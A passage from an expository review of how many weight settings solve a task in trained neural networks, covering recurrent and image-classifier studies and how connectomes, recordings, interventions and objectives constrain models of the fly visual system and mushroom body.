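In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) suggest that solutions to a harder task form thinner slices of weight space that lie further apart, but they did not measure the slices. The weight that must be exactly 1 or exactly 2 shows the same pattern.

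Some of the effect may arise simply because networks trained on harder tasks moved further from their starting weights. If two runs each move a distance s in perpendicular directions, those movements add √2·s to the separation, and doubling s doubles that amount. The measure does not correct for this. It also does not account for sign flips, so it counts some exactly equivalent tanh networks as different.

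Yamins and Nayebi say their theory predicts the result, because reorderings, rescalings and redundant or unused units let many weight settings carry out the same computation. But the weight measure already ignores reorderings, and tanh units have no rescaling symmetry. Of these explanations, only redundant and unused units remain, and a minimal network would have neither.

### Flat directions in image classifiers

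The 2026 work on walks along flat directions, also led by Ann Huang, measured how much freedom surrounds each solution rather than comparing separate training runs. Huang and colleagues trained 75 small convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. To vary size and difficulty, they used five network widths and tasks with 7, 10, 20, 50 or 100 classes, with three seeds for each combination. Every network learned to classify all its training images correctly.

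A direction counted as flat if moving the weights along it by 1% of their size barely changed the network's outputs on 512 training images. The share of flat directions grew with width and shrank with the number of classes, at every threshold tested. Even the smallest network kept a large share of flat directions on the hardest task.

Counting explains part of this trend. By the earlier argument about training examples, 512 images with C outputs each allow at most 512·C sharp directions. From the numbers of weights, one can work out the smallest possible share of flat directions:

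| width | 7 classes | 100 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 (about 76,000 to 82,000 weights) | 95% | 37% |
| 96 (about 2.7 million weights) | 99.9% | 98% |

A task with more classes has more outputs to preserve, whether or not it is harder in any other sense. This less easily explains a second measurement. Huang and colleagues moved along the flat directions and measured the curvature along the way, divided by the number of outputs. This curvature per output still generally rose with the number of classes and fell with network width. On harder tasks there was less room to move, and moving the same distance changed the outputs more.

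This agrees with the results on difficulty from the 3,400 recurrent networks, at least for their dynamics. The two studies seem to conflict on size, since larger networks had more freedom around each solution in one study but ended up more alike in the other.

### What spare units allow

Theiss and colleagues argue that contravariance need not hold for networks with spare units. They studied networks with one hidden layer and compared their *representational similarity matrices*, which record how similar the hidden responses are for each pair of inputs. They proved that if a ReLU network can compute a function with a given matrix, a ReLU network one unit wider can compute the same function with the same matrix. The range of possible scores from comparing these matrices with a fixed reference, such as a brain recording, therefore never shrinks as the network grows. It widens until it reaches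 limits that do not depend on the function.

A hard function thus allows the same eventual range as an easy one, but needs more units to reach it. In a layer of 100 units, a function that requires 10 leaves 90 to spare, and one that requires 90 leaves 10, so difficulty reduces the freedom if the width is fixed. In practice, though, developers build larger networks for harder tasks, and a function that requires 90 units has 810 to spare in a layer of 900. Theiss and colleagues conclude that convergence of representations needs a further explanation, such as a preference for small weights.

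This does not contradict the theorems of Yamins and Nayebi, who assume that networks have no redundant units. They also accept that two networks with matching units can have very different similarity matrices, because one may contain more copies of some units than the other.

### Existing solutions and reached solutions

Most of the remaining conflict disappears once we separate the solutions that exist from those that training reaches. The two-weight network shows how the first set can grow while the second becomes more uniform. Give it n hidden units, so that

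f(x) = Σ aⱼwⱼx

and keep the target at 2x. The optima are all the settings with Σ aⱼwⱼ = 2. Only one direction at each optimum is sharp, so the share of flat directions is 1 in 2 for a single unit and 199 in 200 for a hundred.

As the readout, take the sum of the squared incoming weights, Σ wⱼ². It can be any positive number at an optimum, whatever the width. Now train with very small steps from random starting weights with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, which keeps their total squared size the same on average:

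| hidden units | share of flat directions | possible values of Σ wⱼ² | mean over training runs | standard deviation over runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | any positive number | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 99.5% | any positive number | 2.2 | 0.11 |

The task does not constrain Σ wⱼ² any more tightly in a large network than in a small one. Large networks end training with a value of about 2.2 because the result depends on totals over all the starting weights, and the random differences between units average out when there are many units. Comparing only trained networks could therefore wrongly suggest that the task fixes the value.

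The main results then fit together as follows:

| evidence | which solutions | harder task, same size | larger network, same task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| theorem on matching units | existing ones that are weakly aligned at two layers | more units must match | smaller share must match |
| Theiss and colleagues | existing, same function | fewer spare units | wider range of similarity scores |
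| image classifiers | existing, near one solution | smaller share of flat directions | larger share of flat directions |
| 3,400 recurrent networks | reached by training | dynamics more alike, weights less | more alike in all three respects |

In the first three rows, freedom decreases with task difficulty and increases with network size. The last row is the only one about training, and the only one in which larger networks converge. Huang and colleagues interpret the two studies the same way, saying that larger networks have more alternatives near each solution but training settles into a narrower part of them. They connect this with Huh and colleagues' suggestion that larger models have a stronger bias towards simple solutions.

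The distinction does not settle what happens when the task gets harder and the network gets larger at the same time, as in the models that Huh and colleagues discuss. The harder task shrinks the set of solutions that exist, while the larger network expands it. The net effect depends on how many spare units the network has, which nobody has measured in a large model. The walk that rearranged a vision transformer's representation while largely preserving its outputs suggests that considerable freedom remains.

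The answer matters most for comparisons with brains. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that trained networks and brains will probably converge if both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task, and they speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because smaller brains use less energy. But if large networks resemble each other mainly because of how they are trained, there is less reason to expect brains to resemble them, since brains probably learn differently.

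## What further evidence narrows the set of solutions?

An objective constrains a network only through its outputs. Neuroscientists can also map a circuit's wiring, record activity inside it, or intervene and observe the effect. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, recommends adding constraints from biology because models detailed enough to describe the retina's output cells have too many possible solutions without them.

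In the two-weight network f(x) = awx, where aw = 2, different kinds of evidence rule out different solutions. A wiring map showing that both connections are excitatory rules out solutions in which both weights are negative. Recording a hidden-unit value of 6 when x = 3 shows that w = 2 and therefore a = 1. Forcing the hidden unit to 1 and reading the output gives a directly. Testing new values of x would not help here, because all the exact optima compute the same function, but it can distinguish networks that score equally well but compute different functions.

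### Known wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the motion pathways of the fruit fly. They started from a *connectome*, a map of the synapses between neurons. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, and one neuron affects another only if the connectome contains synapses between them. The strength of a connection is

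α · σ · N

where N is the number of synapses, σ is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, and α is the strength of a single synapse. Genetic data on neurotransmitters supplied most of the signs, and the researchers guessed the rest. Training adjusted one α for each connected pair of cell types, and a time constant and a resting voltage for each type. This gives 734 free parameters, compared with about 2.2 billion if every neuron could connect to every other with its own weight.

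They trained 50 of these models to estimate motion in film clips, without using recordings from flies. They then compared the models' activity with results from 26 experimental studies. For 32 cell types, experiments have established whether the cell responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. The median response across the 50 models matched the experimental result for all 32 types, and the model with the lowest task error matched it for 30.

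Lappalainen and colleagues also built models with less information, which shows what each constraint contributed:

| what the models had | brighter or darker | selective for motion | preferred direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| full wiring and training | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| full wiring, random parameters | accurate | poor | poor |
| connections and signs but no synapse counts, and training | accurate | accurate | poor |

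The wiring alone was enough to predict the preference for brighter or darker light, but predicting the preferred direction of motion required both the task and the synapse counts.

Even with all this information, the 50 models did not agree on everything. T4c cells detect bright edges moving upwards in the fly. In the models, their responses to film clips fell into three clusters:

| T4c cells in the model | average task error |
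| --- | --- |
| prefer upward motion | 5.297 |
| prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| have no preferred direction | 5.357 |

The downward cluster's error is less than 0.4% higher than the upward cluster's, so only a very strict tolerance would exclude it. The two clusters also detect motion differently. Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that inhibit T4c, have opposite preferences for brighter and darker light in the two clusters.

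Across the ensemble, models with lower task error tended to have more realistic motion selectivity (a correlation of 0.60), and Lappalainen and colleagues suggest ranking models by their error. But according to Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, Karaneen and co-workers later retrained ensembles of this model and found that similar task performance did not reliably identify the solutions whose tuning matches experiment.

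A connectome also helps more when it is sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They treated one network as the brain, gave a second network the same pattern of connections but not their strengths, and trained the second on the same task. The median correlation between matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% existed, because training then had many more unknown strengths to set. Adding noisy estimates of the strengths raised the median correlation above 0.9 at every density.

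### Recorded activity

Recording from one cell type can tell us about others. If we keep only the fly models in which T4c prefers upward motion, as it does in the fly, Mi4 and Mi9 also have the correct preferences in the remaining models.

In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many neurons must be recorded to predict the activity of the rest. In their simulations, a "teacher" network stands for the brain, and a "student" network has the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others. Two of the teachers used real fly connectomes, one from the circuits that control movement in larvae and one from the head-direction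 system of adults.

A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance. The minimum number needed depended on the *dimensionality* of the activity, or the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the total number of neurons. As a rough example, suppose five shared signals drive a whole circuit. Those signals can be inferred from a handful of well-chosen neurons, and the wiring determines how strongly they reach every other neuron, whether there are a hundred or ten thousand.

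Without the wiring, the student's predictions for the unrecorded neurons failed, even though it had trained on the same recordings. Wiring and recordings are therefore most useful together. The theory also estimates which neurons to record first, since some reveal more about the rest of the circuit than others.

### When must a connection exist?

Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, reason from recorded activity to wiring. They call a connection *certain* if it is present with the same sign in every network that reproduces a given set of responses.

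In their simplest case, two input neurons drive one ReLU neuron:

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

The experimenter has recorded two responses. The neuron responds with y = 1 when the inputs are (1, 1), and stays silent when they are (1, −1). The first response requires w₁ + w₂ = 1. The second requires only that w₁ − w₂ is zero or negative. Writing d for w₁ − w₂, the solutions are

w₁ = (1 + d)/2 and w₂ = (1 − d)/2, with d ≤ 0

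| d | w₁ | w₂ | size of the weights, √(w₁² + w₂²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −3 | −1 | 2 | 2.24 |

The second weight is at least 0.5 in every solution, so the connection from input 2 is certain and excitatory. The first weight can be positive, zero or negative, so those two responses alone do not determine whether the connection from input 1 exists. If the size of the weights is limited to some W below 1, only solutions with a positive w₁ remain, and both connections are certain. In a linear network, the silent response would have forced d to be zero and fixed both weights at 0.5.

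The general condition applies to any number of inputs, provided that the input patterns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Let y be the overall size of the neuron's responses, the square root of the sum of their squares. A connection is certain exactly when

y > W · √((s² + u²) / (c² + s² + u²))

Each of the three quantities on the right describes the input neuron at the other end of the connection:

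- c is the correlation between its activity and the target neuron's responses.
- s measures its activity in patterns where, judging by that correlation, it should have excited the target, but the target stayed silent.
- u measures how much of its possible activity the experiment left untested.

A strong correlation makes a connection easier to establish, while unexplained silence and untested patterns make it harder. In the simplest case, dividing both input patterns by √2 gives them length 1 and reduces y to 1/√2. Two perpendicular patterns span all possible patterns of two inputs, so u is zero. For input 2, s is also zero because that input was negative when the target was silent. This makes the right side of the condition zero, so the connection is certain for any W. For input 1, c² and s² are both ½, so the condition becomes 1/√2 > W/√2, or W < 1, as before.

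The same calculation works for recurrent networks at a steady state, because each neuron's activity then depends only on its own incoming weights and the activity of the neurons that feed it, but the experimenter has to record all of those neurons. Biswas and Fitzgerald checked the condition by screening random weights in a network of three input and three driven neurons, and the simulations matched the formula. A larger test in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* used about 4,500 recurrent networks found by gradient descent. The theory accurately described how their weights were spread, although the networks reproduced the responses only approximately.

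Tolerating errors can make the sign of a connection uncertain once the tolerance is large enough. Suppose the neuron responds to (1, −1) with 0.1 instead of staying silent. The exact solution is then unique, with w₁ = 0.55 and w₂ = 0.45. But if the experimenter accepts errors of 0.1, a silent neuron also counts as a match. Then d can again be any negative number, and the sign of w₁ is uncertain unless a limit on the weights fixes it. Weak responses therefore provide little evidence about wiring unless the recordings are precise.

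### Interventions and unfamiliar inputs

Wiring and recordings from a single task can leave alternatives that differ only in states the task never produces, but interventions can produce those states. Dhawan silenced the output of the motion-detecting T4 and T5 cells in the 50 fly models of Lappalainen and colleagues. Forty models still passed the motion-estimation test on at most two of eight film clips. The other ten passed on more, although all 50 have the same wiring and objective.

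Interventions can also test rival interpretations of a connectome. Short paths link almost any two neurons in the fly brain, which could mean that signals spread widely. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses a model of the activity to predict that stimulating one of many small circuits has little effect on neurons outside it. It concludes that only experiments that perturb neurons can determine how well signals travel across the brain.

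Models that fit the same recordings can also differ in how well they predict interventions. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues compared how well standard recurrent networks and networks with biological constraints predicted the effects of *optogenetics*, in which experimenters use light to switch chosen neurons on or off. The constraints were important for accurate predictions under these new conditions.

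Unfamiliar inputs are often easier to arrange. Flies see a moving pattern as moving backwards if its contrast flips at every step, an illusion called *reverse-phi*. Dhawan tested the 50 fly models for this illusion at several speeds. With a pattern that repeated every 30°, 46 models showed the reversal at about 99° per second, but only 25 did at 66° per second. The slower pattern is the better choice for narrowing the set, because either response from a real fly would rule out half of the models.

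### When the assumed objective is wrong

Each of these methods can rule out solutions that conflict with a measurement, but the remaining solutions may all share a mistake. Suppose a circuit computes 3x, but a researcher assumes that it computes 2x. Every two-weight network trained on that assumption has aw = 2, so the readout is identifiable and the same for every random seed, but the correct value is 3. Measuring the circuit's output at x = 3 would reveal the error, because the output is 9 instead of the predicted 6, whereas training more networks on the same assumption would not.

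Lappalainen and colleagues propose using consistency across their ensemble as a measure of confidence in predictions for cell types that nobody has tested. Consistency is a measure of how tightly the wiring and the task together determine a prediction, but it can't be used to check whether the task is the right one, since all 50 models were trained on it. Their approach's success on the 32 cell types is stronger evidence for it, because training did not use recordings from those cells.

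An ensemble of models can largely agree on an answer that is wrong for the fly, as one failed prediction shows. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated ramps from dark to light, and this response depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 fly models would signal motion in the direction in which flies turn, and that reversing the ramps would reverse that direction. Only three models met the criterion for each version, and none met it for both. Most models barely responded, and the typical response was less than 3% of the response to a moving pattern.

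The objective is a plausible cause of the failure. The correct motion estimate for a stationary image is zero, so training discourages the response that flies have. Ordinary image-processing networks that Dhawan trained on the same task, without the fly's wiring, also failed the test. However, they had the same training film and simulated eye, and Dhawan did not have the brightness values from the original experiment, so the results do not establish that the objective caused the failure.

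Those ordinary networks also showed reverse-phi at some speeds. So although the fly models predicted the illusion correctly without being trained on it, their success is weak evidence that they work as the fly does. A correct prediction supports a model more strongly if models built on other assumptions fail to make it.

Sometimes a new measurement leaves no acceptable solution. In the two-input example, weights with a total size below 0.71 cannot reproduce the responses. If an experiment showed that the real weights were smaller than that, the model of the neuron would have to be wrong.

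Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, modelled the mushroom body, the part of the fly brain that learns to associate odours with reward or punishment. Liu tested whether the real wiring from its odour-coding neurons, the Kenyon cells, supports memory better than a version with those connections shuffled across cell subtypes. The connectome left seven properties of the model unspecified, so Liu tried 200 combinations of them. The real wiring was more accurate by 0.09 when each wiring had its own best settings, but the shuffled wiring was more accurate by the same amount when Liu allowed only settings consistent with independent data.

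The result depended mainly on the share of active Kenyon cells that belonged to one subtype. Imaging of real flies suggests this share is about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring did not learn. Since real flies do learn, Liu concludes that the model is inadequate, not that the fly's wiring is poor. Keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved learning in every comparison.

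The prediction depends on the wiring, the neuron model and the objective, so a failure like this could come from a wrong assumption about any of them. Changing one at a time can help find which. For the stationary ramps, one could train the same fly wiring on a different objective and see whether the missing response appears.
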